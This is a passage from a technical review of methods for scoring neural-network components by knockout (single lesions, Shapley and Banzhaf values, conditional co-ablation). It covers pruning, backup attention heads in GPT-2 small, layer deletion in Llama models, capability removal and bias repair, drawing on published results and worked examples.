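Averaging only over sets of the size we want to keep does better. If we rank each component by comparing the average score of the sets of that size that include it with the average of those that don't, the ranking is correct at all three sizes in this network, but it can fail in others. Suppose we want to keep two of four components W, X, Y and Z. Any pair with W scores 4, X and Y together score 5, and the other two pairs score 0. W ranks first, so we would keep it and score 4, although keeping X and Y would score 5.

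### Interchangeable copies

Redundancy causes most of these errors, and its effect on each rule is easy to calculate. Suppose a network has m ≥ 2 interchangeable copies of a component. Any one copy adds u to the score, and further copies add nothing.

- The single-lesion effect of a copy is 0, because the others cover for it.
- The leave-one-in effect is u, because no other copy is on.
- The Shapley value is u/m. In a random order only the first copy to come on adds u, and each copy is equally likely to be first.
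- The Banzhaf value is u/2^(m−1). A copy adds u only when the other m − 1 are all off, and each is off with probability ½.

*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) proves the last two formulas for groups of redundant training examples. At other retention rates p, the score is u(1 − p)^(m−1), by the same reasoning as for the Banzhaf value.

The actual effects of deletion are very different from these scores. Deleting the first m − 1 copies doesn't change performance, and deleting the last one lowers it by u. A good pruning order would therefore delete all but one of the copies early and keep the last one until late. A fixed ranking can't do this, because all four rules give interchangeable components the same score, which places them next to each other.

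The number of copies affects how bad the result is. Suppose the copies are together worth 6, and a separate component adds 1 regardless of the rest.

| Copies | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | What either ranking deletes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | the separate component, at a cost of 1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.012 | all ten copies, at a cost of 6 |

With two copies, pruning by the ranking keeps both and needlessly removes the separate component. With ten, it removes the whole group to keep a component worth 1.

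*A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* (2025) reports that the Shapley value "systematically overweights redundant parameters" because it averages. By the formulas above, this is true for the first m − 1 deletions, since each copy is assigned u/m but deleting it has no effect. For the last copy, u/m is too low, and it falls further as the number of copies grows. For the whole group, the Shapley value is exactly right because the m shares add up to u. So it overweights redundant parts only if the user intends to leave some of them in place.

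The paper instead proposes judging a parameter by how fast its marginal contribution decays as others join it. This separates a copy, whose contribution falls from u to 0, from a component that always adds the same amount. But the contribution of every copy decays in the same way, so keeping the last one requires measuring the decay again after the others have been pruned.

Brajovic and colleagues show how pruning by Shapley value can do damage, using eight training examples in groups of three, two, two and one. Each group is worth the same, and any one member is enough to keep its group's value, so four examples can be removed without losing any value. The Shapley value is a third of a group's worth for each example in the group of three, a half for each example in the groups of two, and the full worth for the single example. Removing the lowest-ranked examples first deletes the whole group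 of three, so the third deletion loses that group's value.

They found a similar pattern when pruning a real dataset of small photographs. Banzhaf rankings beat random deletion until about half the data was gone. Beyond that, a ranking estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random, while one from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead. More computation should make the Banzhaf values more accurate, but that doesn't improve pruning if they measure the wrong quantity.

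### How large is a 14-fold effect?

The sorting transformers in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* have redundant components. The paper reports that knocking these out together does 14 times the damage predicted from knocking out each one alone.

That ratio is the joint drop in accuracy, 43.8 percentage points, divided by the average drop for a single component, 3.1 points. The divisor should be the sum of the individual drops. The paper doesn't state how many components each joint knockout removed, but it counts 35 attention heads of this kind across the ten networks. If the joint knockouts removed all of them, about 3.5 per network, the individual drops would add up to roughly 11 points and the ratio would be about 4. If they removed two per network, as in the paper's other pruning tests, the ratio would be about 7.

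The redundancy is real either way, because the individual drops would add up to the joint drop only if the group contained about 14 of each network's 20 components. But one of the ten networks did not show it. Its individual drops averaged 9 points and its joint drop was 14, which is less than the sum of the individual drops for any group of two or more.

For pruning, the order of the components in the list matters more than the size of the ratio. Deleting all of these components together would ruin most of the networks, even though each would look like a good candidate in a single-lesion ranking.

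### Tests on small networks

The case for Shapley pruning is strongest when retraining can't repair a bad choice. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, begin with a toy network of four hidden units that outputs the larger of two numbers. One unit does nothing, two are each active on half of the inputs, and one is always active. They want a score to be zero for the idle unit, equal for the two that are active half the time, and highest for the one that is always active. Shapley values meet these requirements, but four popular shortcuts based on weight size, how often a unit is active, or gradients do not.

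Single lesions would also have passed this test. With both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, as in the paper, removing the idle unit adds nothing to the mean squared error, removing a half-time unit adds about 2.1, and removing the always-active unit adds about 29.2. The toy example is a good argument for switching units off and measuring the effect, but it gives no reason to prefer Shapley's weights.

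The main experiments have the same limitation. Ancona and colleagues took a trained image network, deleted each layer's filters one by one in the order given by each score, and averaged the rise in the loss over all the deletions. They did not retrain the network.

| Dataset | Shapley ranking | Best of the four shortcuts | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
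| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Pruning by the Shapley ranking clearly damages the network less than pruning by the shortcuts. In a second test, Ancona and colleagues computed the scores from only 100 images and pruned most of the layers in turn, again without retraining. The Shapley ranking performed best in all four combinations of dataset and pruning level, while the second-best method varied.

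Ancona and colleagues ranked each unit by its mean Shapley value across images plus twice the standard deviation. A unit can help with some images and hurt with others, so its mean may be close to zero even though many images depend on it. They report that adding the standard deviation worked significantly better than using the mean alone. Some of their ranking's advantage may come from this adjustment, which would be just as easy to apply to single lesions.

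They also showed that low scores can mark harmful components. When they deleted every unit with a negative average Shapley value from untrained networks with random weights, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10% to 50% in the best of five attempts.

Adamczewski and colleagues compared Shapley values and single lesions with each other and with the best possible choice of nodes. They used two layers of a small digit-recognition network, one with 10 nodes and one with 20. For each number of nodes from one to five, they found the best set to delete and the best set to keep, then measured how much each ranking's choices overlapped with those sets. Overlap is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. The overall score gives more weight to larger sets.

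| Task | Single lesions | Exact Shapley | Shapley from sampled orders | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes to delete, layer of 10 | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Nodes to delete, layer of 20 | 0.33 | not computed | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| Nodes to keep, layer of 10 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.874 |
| Nodes to keep, layer of 20 | 0.332 | not computed | 0.452 | 0.6 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that exact Shapley values give the best ranking, but their own figures are more mixed. In the layer of 10 nodes, single lesions were slightly better at finding the nodes to keep, and for deletion they did as well as the sampled Shapley values that people would use in practice. In the layer of 20, sampled Shapley values had a clearer lead, but only for choosing which nodes to keep.

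In the layer of 20, even an ideal ranking reaches only 0.74 for deletion because the best sets to delete aren't nested, just as in the four-component network. Adamczewski and colleagues describe a layer where node 5 is the best single node to delete but nodes 2 and 7 are the best pair, so a ranking that starts with node 5 can't select the best pair.

A ranking can prune quite well despite a low overlap with the reference set. If A and B are equally dispensable and the reference set contains A but not B, choosing B counts as a complete miss, although pruning B does no more harm than pruning A. A layer with many redundant nodes could produce many such misses.

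### Shapley, Banzhaf and a tuned rate

Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of averages, on another small digit-recognition network. When they scored the neurons once and kept the highest-scoring ones, their tuned Banzhaf value, with a retention rate of 0.225, did best, followed by the Shapley value and then the ordinary Banzhaf value.

Deleting neurons in stages and rescoring the survivors each time changed the result. The tuned value was then clearly worse than both others. This makes sense, because a rate of 0.225 describes a network near the end of pruning. The early stages choose which few neurons to remove from a nearly complete network, and the nearly complete states matter for that decision.

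With 22.5% of the neurons left, accuracy was 0.585 after a single round of scoring and 0.871 after pruning in stages with rescoring. Building the network up from nothing reached 0.916 with a similar amount of computation. Building up also does better in the four-component network when only one component is kept, but it fails when two are kept, so the better method could easily differ in another network.

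The ranking of the rules didn't carry over to other tasks. In two small text classifiers, Shapley values beat Banzhaf values. In AlexNet, a larger image network, neither beat simply deleting whatever has the smallest weights. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that their estimates were too noisy for a network of that size. They had to score each layer separately and use the weight sizes to set how many neurons each layer would keep. Their method did better on AlexNet only when they computed the scores and tested the result on the same data, which is not a fair comparison.

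### Deleting layers from language models

Language models are a more practical target, because deleting an entire layer makes them faster on ordinary hardware. The mathematics is also easier, since a model with 7 billion parameters may have only 32 layers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which ranking layers by their individual effects misses a better pair to delete. The best single layer to delete was layer 27, which gave a perplexity of 14.98 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better), and layer 10 was next. Deleting both gave 15.4535, and rescoring the layers after the first deletion led to the same pair. Deleting layers 10 and 11 instead gave a slightly lower perplexity of 15.4279.

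The best sets of layers aren't nested in a real language model either. The mistake raised perplexity by less than 0.2%, but such errors would matter more if they grew as more layers were removed.

They grow much larger if nobody rescores the remaining layers after each deletion. Ding and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2, a language model with 32 layers. One method deletes the layers with the lowest single-lesion effects. Another, SLEB, deletes one layer at a time and rescores the rest. Their own method averages each layer's marginal contribution over networks with between 18 and 30 working layers.

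| Method | 3 layers deleted | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lesions, scored once | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 304.5 |
| SLEB, rescored after each deletion | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Average over networks with 18 to 30 layers | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |

The numbers are perplexities on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The lists of deleted layers suggest why the single-lesion ranking does so badly. Its first nine deletions are adjacent layers, 21 to 29. Each is probably dispensable as long as its neighbors are there, like A and B in the four-component network. The other two methods spread their deletions more widely. SLEB also uses a slightly different score from the single-lesion method, so rescoring may not explain the whole gap between them.

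Ding and colleagues' method gave a lower perplexity than SLEB on the Wikipedia text in eight of twelve cases, covering three models and four pruning levels, although they report that it is consistently superior. In the worst of the other four cases, with 12 layers removed from Llama 3, its perplexity was 304.5 and SLEB's was 126.9. SLEB also needs much less computation. Deleting 12 of 32 layers one at a time takes 318 tests of the model, while Ding and colleagues tested 8,000 partly disabled models to compute their averages.

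They call their scores Shapley values, but a true Shapley value gives equal weight to networks of each size, whether two, five or 25 layers are working. Their scores use only five sizes, and on average three quarters of the layers are working. This makes them closer to weighted Banzhaf values with a retention rate of about 0.75.

That restriction matters. Ding and colleagues tried other mixtures of set sizes and deleted nine layers according to the resulting scores each time. Perplexity was 24.6 with 18 to 30 working layers, 32.2 when four of the five sizes were between 10 and 16 layers, and 60.0 with completely random sets. If "random" means that each layer is on with probability ½, 60.0 is the result for the ordinary Banzhaf value.

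This is the best evidence that scores should come from networks about as damaged as the pruned one will be. Such matching can fail, as it does in the four-component network, but it helped a lot with real layers, probably because a language model missing half its layers performs close to chance.

The damage used to score components should match the planned pruning in type as well as amount. *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (Marini, 2026) studies which layers to spare in a milder kind of pruning, which sets half the weights in a layer to zero but leaves the layer in place. Scores computed by applying this pruning to a layer consistently led to better choices than scores computed by removing the layer completely. An essential layer may still work with half its weights, or it may tolerate their loss badly.

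### Searching for a set instead of ranking components

Someone who wants the best set of layers to delete can also search for it directly, by testing every possible set if the cut is small. There are 4,960 ways to delete three of 32 layers, so the 8,000 tests that Ding and colleagues used for their averages would have been enough to try them all. There are about 226 million ways to delete 12 layers, which is too many to test.

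The usual compromise is to search by swapping. The search starts by deleting any set of components of the right size, then restores one, deletes another and keeps the change if the score improves. In the four-component network, pruning by the single-lesion ranking deletes A and B, which leaves a score of 1. Restoring B and deleting D raises the score to 6, the best possible for two survivors. With three deletions, restoring D and deleting the survivor also fixes the result. EvoPress, an evolutionary search for compressing language models, works on the same principle. It makes random changes to a compressed model while keeping the overall compression fixed, tests the variants and continues from the best ones.

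Swapping may miss a pair of components that help only when both are present, because restoring either one alone brings no improvement. Larger changes or several starting points reduce this risk but require more tests. The search also has to be rerun for every size, whereas one ranking covers all sizes. The best set found in thousands of tests may have scored well partly by chance on the particular test text, so it needs to be checked on text not used in the search.

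Scores can still be useful for choosing where to start, but Ding and colleagues built something better. To save computation, they trained a small network to predict the language model's performance with any given set of layers missing. On new sets of the same sizes, it explained about 94% of the variance. They then averaged these predictions into one score per layer and deleted the layers with the lowest scores. This lost the information about which layers can replace each other. They could have kept it by searching the predictions for the best set and testing the most promising candidates on the real model.

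The predictions are good only for sets close in size to those used for training. When the new sets included many with only 12 to 16 working layers, the share of variance explained dropped to 25%. A search that relies on the predictions would therefore have to stay within that range of sizes used for training.

Brajovic and colleagues compared ranking training examples with selecting them as a set. Their method scores each training example separately on each test question instead of averaging over the questions. It then selects the whole set at once, giving little or no credit for helping with a question that the rest of the set already covers well. This makes it less likely to select many examples that help with the same questions and none that help with others.

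This method did best in 28 of 36 cases, or 24 without special tuning, across six datasets with 5% to 30% of the data kept. With 5% of the small photographs kept, its accuracy was 43%, compared with 33% for a Banzhaf ranking and 32% for random choice. Performance fell sharply when Brajovic and colleagues dropped the limit on credit per question, which turns the method back into a Banzhaf ranking based on the same estimates. So the gain came from how they chose the set, not from better measurements.

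The same approach could work for network components, although these tests were on training examples and each involved training a new model on the remaining data. A researcher who knocks out each attention head already measures its effect on every test question, but usually averages those effects before looking at which questions depend on which heads. Two heads with the same average effect may help with the same questions or with completely different ones, and deleting both is clearly a mistake only in the second case.

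### Pruning with retraining

So far v has measured the network's performance right after deletion. Many people retrain a pruned network before using it, and then the relevant score is each set's performance after retraining. This can change which set is best.

In the four-component network, the best pair to delete is D and either A or B, which leaves a score of 6. Deleting A and B leaves only 1. But if C can learn to read the signal directly and no other component can learn D's job, then after retraining, the network without A and B scores 7, while the one without A and D still scores 6. A knockout measures how much the current network relies on a component, not how hard it would be for the others to learn the same job.

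With enough retraining, the choice of score may hardly matter. Ancona and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks recovered equally well whether they were pruned at random or by any of several scores. In their own experiments, the choice made less difference as they retrained on more data, so they concentrated on cases with little data, such as a network whose original training set isn't public.

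Retraining also makes results harder to interpret. Adamczewski and colleagues used sampled Shapley values to shrink an image network from 15 million parameters to 0.68 million, and retrained the pruned network on the full training set. Its error rose from 5.4% to 7.9%. This result compares well with those of other published methods, but the comparison didn't include the other three rules. Shapley pruning can therefore produce a good small network, but we can't tell from this result whether single lesions with the same retraining would have done as well.

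Light retraining doesn't erase the differences. Ding and colleagues retrained their pruned language models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Retraining improved perplexity at every pruning level, with the largest gains after heavy pruning. With 12 layers removed, their method had the lowest perplexity both before and after retraining. Removing the wrong layers apparently damages a language model too much for brief retraining to close the gap.

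The most direct method is to retrain every candidate set and compare the results, but this takes far too much compute for more than a handful of sets. A faster option is to use knockouts to find a few good sets, retrain each of them briefly and continue with the one that recovers best. If a randomly chosen set of the same size recovers just as well, there is no reason to run thousands of tests to compute scores.

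## Where a behavior can be removed or a fault repaired

Pruning cuts components that the network can lose without harm. Removing a behavior requires finding a small set of components whose loss ends that behavior and leaves everything else intact. Redundancy makes pruning easier and removing a behavior harder, because a behavior with two routes through the network survives the loss of either one.

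### Minimal removal sets

Suppose the unwanted behavior in the invented network is the one worth 6 points, which needs C and at least one of A and B. A removal set is a set of components whose knockout ends the behavior, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do so. The network has two minimal removal sets, {C} and {A, B}. Single lesions find only {C}, because knocking out A or B alone leaves the behavior unchanged.

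Now suppose C also passes on a second signal, which supports a useful behavior worth another 6 points. Knocking out C would end both behaviors, so {A, B} is the only acceptable choice. A search that starts from the components with large single-lesion effects won't find it.

A removal set must include at least one member of every set that can produce the behavior by itself, because the behavior continues if a knockout leaves any of those sets intact. Here those sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. C belongs to both, so removing it alone stops the behavior, as does removing A and B together.

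This reasoning assumes that extra working components never suppress the behavior, which isn't true of GPT-2 small. In the task of naming the other person at the store, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with values from sentences that contained other names. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing more heads can therefore restore part of the behavior.

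Exhaustive search is practical only for very small sets. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, but about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backups in this task. Component scores can narrow the search.

We can compare the four rules by using each one to score the invented network's components for the unwanted behavior, then subtracting each component's score for what we want to keep. We want to keep the second behavior (6 points whenever C works) and D's separate job (1 point).

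| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 0 | 0 | −6 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

A component that took part in neither behavior would score 0. Single lesions and leave-one-in effects also give A and B 0, so neither rule identifies them as targets. The Shapley and Banzhaf values for A and B are positive, because both rules include states in which C works and only one of its suppliers does. Averaging over many states can therefore reveal a redundant route that testing one component at a time misses, which is a strong argument for it.

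A high retention rate suits light pruning but is a poor choice for finding redundant routes. Suppose interchangeable copies are together worth u. At p = 0.95, each of two copies scores 0.05u, but each of three scores only 0.0025u, which sampling error could easily hide. The Shapley value of each of the three is still u/3.

Positive Shapley values still don't prove that removing A and B will end the behavior, since a network without redundancy can have the same values. The researcher has to remove the whole set and measure both the unwanted behavior and the network's other behavior.

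### Carrying, stopping and editing

The parts of a network that carry a behavior can differ from the parts whose knockout stops it and from the best parts to edit. In the invented network, A, B and C carry the unwanted behavior, because all three handle the signal whenever it occurs. Knocking out C stops the behavior, and so does knocking out A and B together. The best edit may be to retrain C to ignore A and B but still pass on the useful signal, which no knockout can achieve. If D has access to the same input, retraining D could even cancel C's response to the signal, although D played no part in the behavior before.

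The studies below mostly show where a behavior can be stopped. They are weaker evidence about where the network carries that behavior, and weaker still about where to edit it.

### Finding backups after a first knockout

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, is designed to find redundant routes. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the heads already known to perform a task. The method then tests every other head u twice:

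growth of u = (effect of knocking out u with S off) − (effect of knocking out u with S on).

In the invented network with S = {A}, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 6. C's effect is 6 with or without A, so its growth is 0 even though C is essential. The subtraction leaves only the importance that a component gained from the loss of S.

To measure an effect, Gong and colleagues record how the knockout changes the logit of every word in the vocabulary. They take the variance of these changes, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model, and average it over the prompts. Raising all the logits equally counts as no effect, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method can be used without knowing the right answer. For 141 candidate heads it takes 284 runs, about twice as many as single lesions.

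They also prove that some scores taken from the intact network cannot distinguish a backup from a useless component. Their example is a network whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 when it is off, and b is the backup's output, which is 1 unless the backup is knocked out. Another component also outputs 1, but nothing reads it. When q = 1, the network's output is 1 whatever b is, so neither knocking out the backup nor slightly changing its output has any effect. Single lesions and gradients therefore give the backup the same score as the useless component. When q = 0, the network's output equals b, so the backup is essential.

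The proof doesn't apply to the other three rules. In this example, the backup's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both ½ and its leave-one-in effect is 1, while the useless component gets 0 under all three. Gong and colleagues didn't test any of these rules on GPT-2, so we don't know whether conditional co-ablation would find GPT-2's backups better than averaging over many states would.

Conditional co-ablation can also miss redundant components. If the invented network had a third supplier that could replace A or B, knocking out A would leave two suppliers, and neither one's effect would grow. The method would detect the last copy only if the primary set contained all the others. Real heads rarely replace each other this perfectly, so their effects may start to grow before all the other copies are removed.

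### The name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, where eight documented backup heads help limit the drop in the margin, from 2.57 to 2.29, when the three name movers are off. The table shows how well various scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen one of the other heads, so guessing would give 0.5.

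| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect measured only after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers in the intact network | 0.93 |

The growth score is clearly better than single lesions at this task. The result depends on removing the right heads, since the probability fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage and lay at similar depths. With the right heads, the result hardly depends on the substitute value. The growth score achieved 0.974 with means and 0.961 with resampled values, compared with 0.753 and 0.691 for single lesions.

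Surprisingly, the score in the last row of the table requires no knockouts. The proof doesn't apply to this score, because it covers scores that consider one component by itself, and this one compares each head with the name movers. Comparing activity takes little compute and might therefore supply good candidates before a second round of knockouts.

Even when this probability is high, the top of the ranking can include heads that aren't documented backups. Only four of the eight heads with the largest growth were documented backups, and six of the eight documented backups were in the top 20. The documented list may be incomplete, so some of the other heads could also be backups.

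The direct contributions to the margin support this.

| Heads | Name movers working | Name movers off |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| All other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads together gained 1.16, so about half the compensation came from outside the documented backups. Some of that half presumably came from heads that had been suppressing the right name and now suppressed it less.

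To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the eight heads with the largest growth lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, although the random sets varied a lot. Heads chosen for similar activity gave a larger drop of 1.97.

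Calling these backups "dormant" is misleading, though. When the researchers turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the average effect of knocking out a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. A component that stayed inactive until a failure would not have responded so evenly. This fits the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

### Do the backups really grow?

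That even rise is an average over eight heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers barely respond to the loss of the name movers. The effect of the fourth, L10H6, grew by 0.10. Gong and colleagues use L10H6 as their worked example and found that its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, the average effect of the eight backups on the margin at least doubled when the name movers were off, from 0.05 to 0.10 in one and from 0.06 to 0.19 in the other. But in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, two heads that don't behave like name movers, L11H2 and L10H2, account for about four fifths of the increase, so a group can respond strongly even when several of its heads hardly change.

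How researchers originally chose the eight heads helps explain this. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, they chose heads with an effect above 2% after the name movers had been knocked out. A head that already had an effect that large before the knockout could qualify even if its effect didn't grow.

The studies also knock out heads differently. In their main experiments, Gong and colleagues replace a head's output with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace it with the head's output on the same sentence with different names. The resampling check by Gong and colleagues also differs from the method used by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, because it takes values from random positions in other sentences of the same task.

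The definitions of growth also differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the margin between the two names. The growth score includes changes to any word, whether they help or hurt, and less than 1% of each backup's measured effect lay in the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore have a high growth score without increasing its support for the right answer. Measuring each head's effect on the margin with both kinds of substitute, on the same sentences, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

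### Removing the backups doesn't remove the behavior

Knocking out all three name movers and all eight backups lowered the margin by 1.30, about half of its original value. These eleven heads contribute heavily to writing the name, but knocking them out doesn't remove the behavior, since the network still got 71% of the cases right.

Removing heads in earlier layers works about as well. Gong and colleagues report that removing the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name, lowered the margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Many later heads depend on these heads, as they do on C in the invented network, and removing them raises the same problem. Induction heads also help the model continue sequences it has seen before, so removing them would impair other tasks too.

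The best method for finding backups can differ from the best method for ending the behavior. A gradient-based score was poor at identifying backups, but removing its eight highest-ranked heads along with the three name movers lowered accuracy to 18%. When the eight heads with the largest growth were removed with the name movers instead, accuracy was still 78%. However, removing the gradient-based set changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the growth-based set.

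Gong and colleagues ran a test closer to the practical problem on eight other language models, measuring how well each could continue a random sequence of words that had already appeared once. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by various scores, then compared the total damage with that from removing the same four plus ten random heads. A value of 2 means twice as much damage as with the random heads.

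| Model | Growth | Single lesions | Gradient-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |

Growth beat random choice in all eight models, but it beat single lesions in only five, and in one of those the margin was negligible. It did much better than single lesions only in Qwen, where the gradient-based score did equally well. Conditional co-ablation is therefore a good second step when removing a known group of heads has not ended a behavior, but single lesions remain a strong alternative for choosing what to remove.

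The growth score is also a weak guide to how much each head compensates. Gong and colleagues removed a primary set in GPT-2 small, then held each head at its usual output and measured how much repair was lost. The rank correlation between growth and the repair lost averaged 0.12 across four kinds of primary set, and was 0.20 for the name movers.

### Removing a capability from a larger model

The test is harder in larger models, where the aim is to remove a whole skill rather than one sentence pattern. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove mathematics, code generation, swearing and rhyming by setting five attention heads to zero. They compared several ways of choosing the five from the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

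One method knocks out the most damaging head, rescores the rest and repeats. Another ranks the heads once by their single-lesion effects. The proposed method knocks out random sets of heads, usually 1% to 5% of them at a time, and fits a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Without that thresholding, it would estimate weighted Banzhaf values at retention rates of 0.95 to 0.99.

| Capability | Rescored after each knockout | Single lesions, scored once | Regression on random knockouts |
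|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code generation | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |
| Tests of the model needed | 5,120 | 1,024 | 100 or 200 |

The numbers are percentage drops in performance on the target capability. Average performance on general benchmarks fell by less than 3 points in every case.

Rescoring did the most damage every time, and its lead over a single round of scoring was largest for swearing and rhyming. We would expect this if some heads can compensate for the loss of others, although rescoring can still miss a pair whose members have no effect alone. Single lesions and the regression each beat the other twice. These results show that averages at a high retention rate can find useful targets with far fewer runs, but not that averaging is better than single lesions in general.

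The method saves fewer tests than the last row suggests, because Bair and colleagues try several combinations of the number of random sets and their size, then keep the one whose heads do the most damage when lesioned. Running all nine combinations they recommend as a starting point would take 1,800 tests, more than lesioning every head once.

Removing some heads damaged performance on almost every task. Without head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B's average performance fell by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code generation and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model often repeated a single sentence instead of reasoning about a math problem. A ranking based only on mathematics would put this head near the top, and removing it would suppress the model's mathematical ability, but it would also damage other abilities. Bair and colleagues compare results across tasks and filter out such "universal"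 heads.

The remaining heads are necessary for much of the skill but not sufficient for it. In preliminary experiments, keeping only the heads specific to a task gave poor results on that task. Turning off five math heads also removed only part of the skill, lowering accuracy on word problems from 78.5% to 30.1%.

A large drop in a test score can also be misleading. Bair and colleagues tried to locate hazardous knowledge using multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, knocking out one head reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. It did the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test with a very similar format, but did not affect performance on other benchmarks. The model may therefore have needed the head to answer this type of question rather than to know the material. In the 8-billion-parameter model, no method they tried caused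 a large drop in accuracy on the hazardous questions.

### Repairing a network by switching parts off

The same search can repair a fault if some components do more harm than good. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scores the filters of image networks by their Shapley values, knocking out each filter by fixing its output at its average. The scores can measure a filter's contribution to accuracy, to the difference in performance between groups of people, or to resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to fool the network.

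"Neuron Shapley" used Shapley values to study a face recognition network that made biased predictions against Black women. The method identified a few filters as responsible for the disparity, and switching them off reduced it without much loss of overall accuracy. The method also found the filters that made a network most vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Such repairs need no retraining, which is useful for someone who has the network but not its training data.

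Computing these scores for a network with 17,216 filters required two shortcuts. The algorithm knocks out filters in a random order and stops measuring once performance falls below a threshold, treating the remaining contributions as zero. It also stops sampling a filter once the estimate is precise enough to tell whether the filter is among the 100 most important. The first shortcut saves a lot of computation by ignoring heavily damaged states, where most filters make no measurable difference, but as a result much of the Shapley value's distinctive weighting has little effect on the scores.

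A network's accuracy can depend heavily on a few filters. Knocking out the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier, from 74% to 38%. Knocking out 20 reduced it to 8%, while knocking out 20 random filters made no difference. To find filters that matter for one class of image, such as zebras, Ghorbani and Zou first exclude the 20% that contribute most to overall accuracy. This protects filters that the whole network needs, much as excluding universal heads does in language models.

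Ghorbani and Zou emphasize that their method finds important filters better than common methods based on activation patterns. This doesn't show that it does better than single lesions or Banzhaf values. A repair that switches off a few filters leaves nearly all the others working, so the natural comparison would be with scores from almost intact networks.

### Comparing target and reference examples

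Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, account for the need to spare other behavior when they select components. Their method, COAR, fits a separate linear regression for each image to the results of random knockouts. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they knock out 5% of the filters at a time, so the scores are close to weighted Banzhaf values with a retention rate of 0.95. The score function is the margin between the network's output for the right class and its highest output for a wrong class.

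An editing procedure called COAR-Edit then compares each filter's scores on two groups of images. The target images show the behavior that the researcher wants to change, and the reference images represent everything else. For each filter, the procedure computes

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R),

where μ is the filter's average score in a group, σ² is the variance of its scores, n is the number of images, and T and R stand for target and reference. This is the statistic that a t-test uses to check whether two averages differ. To make the network worse on the target images, COAR-Edit removes the filters with the highest τ. To make it better, it removes those with the lowest.

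Some invented numbers show what τ rewards. Each group has 25 images.

| Filter | Average score on target images | Average score on reference images | Standard deviation in each group | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 7.1 |

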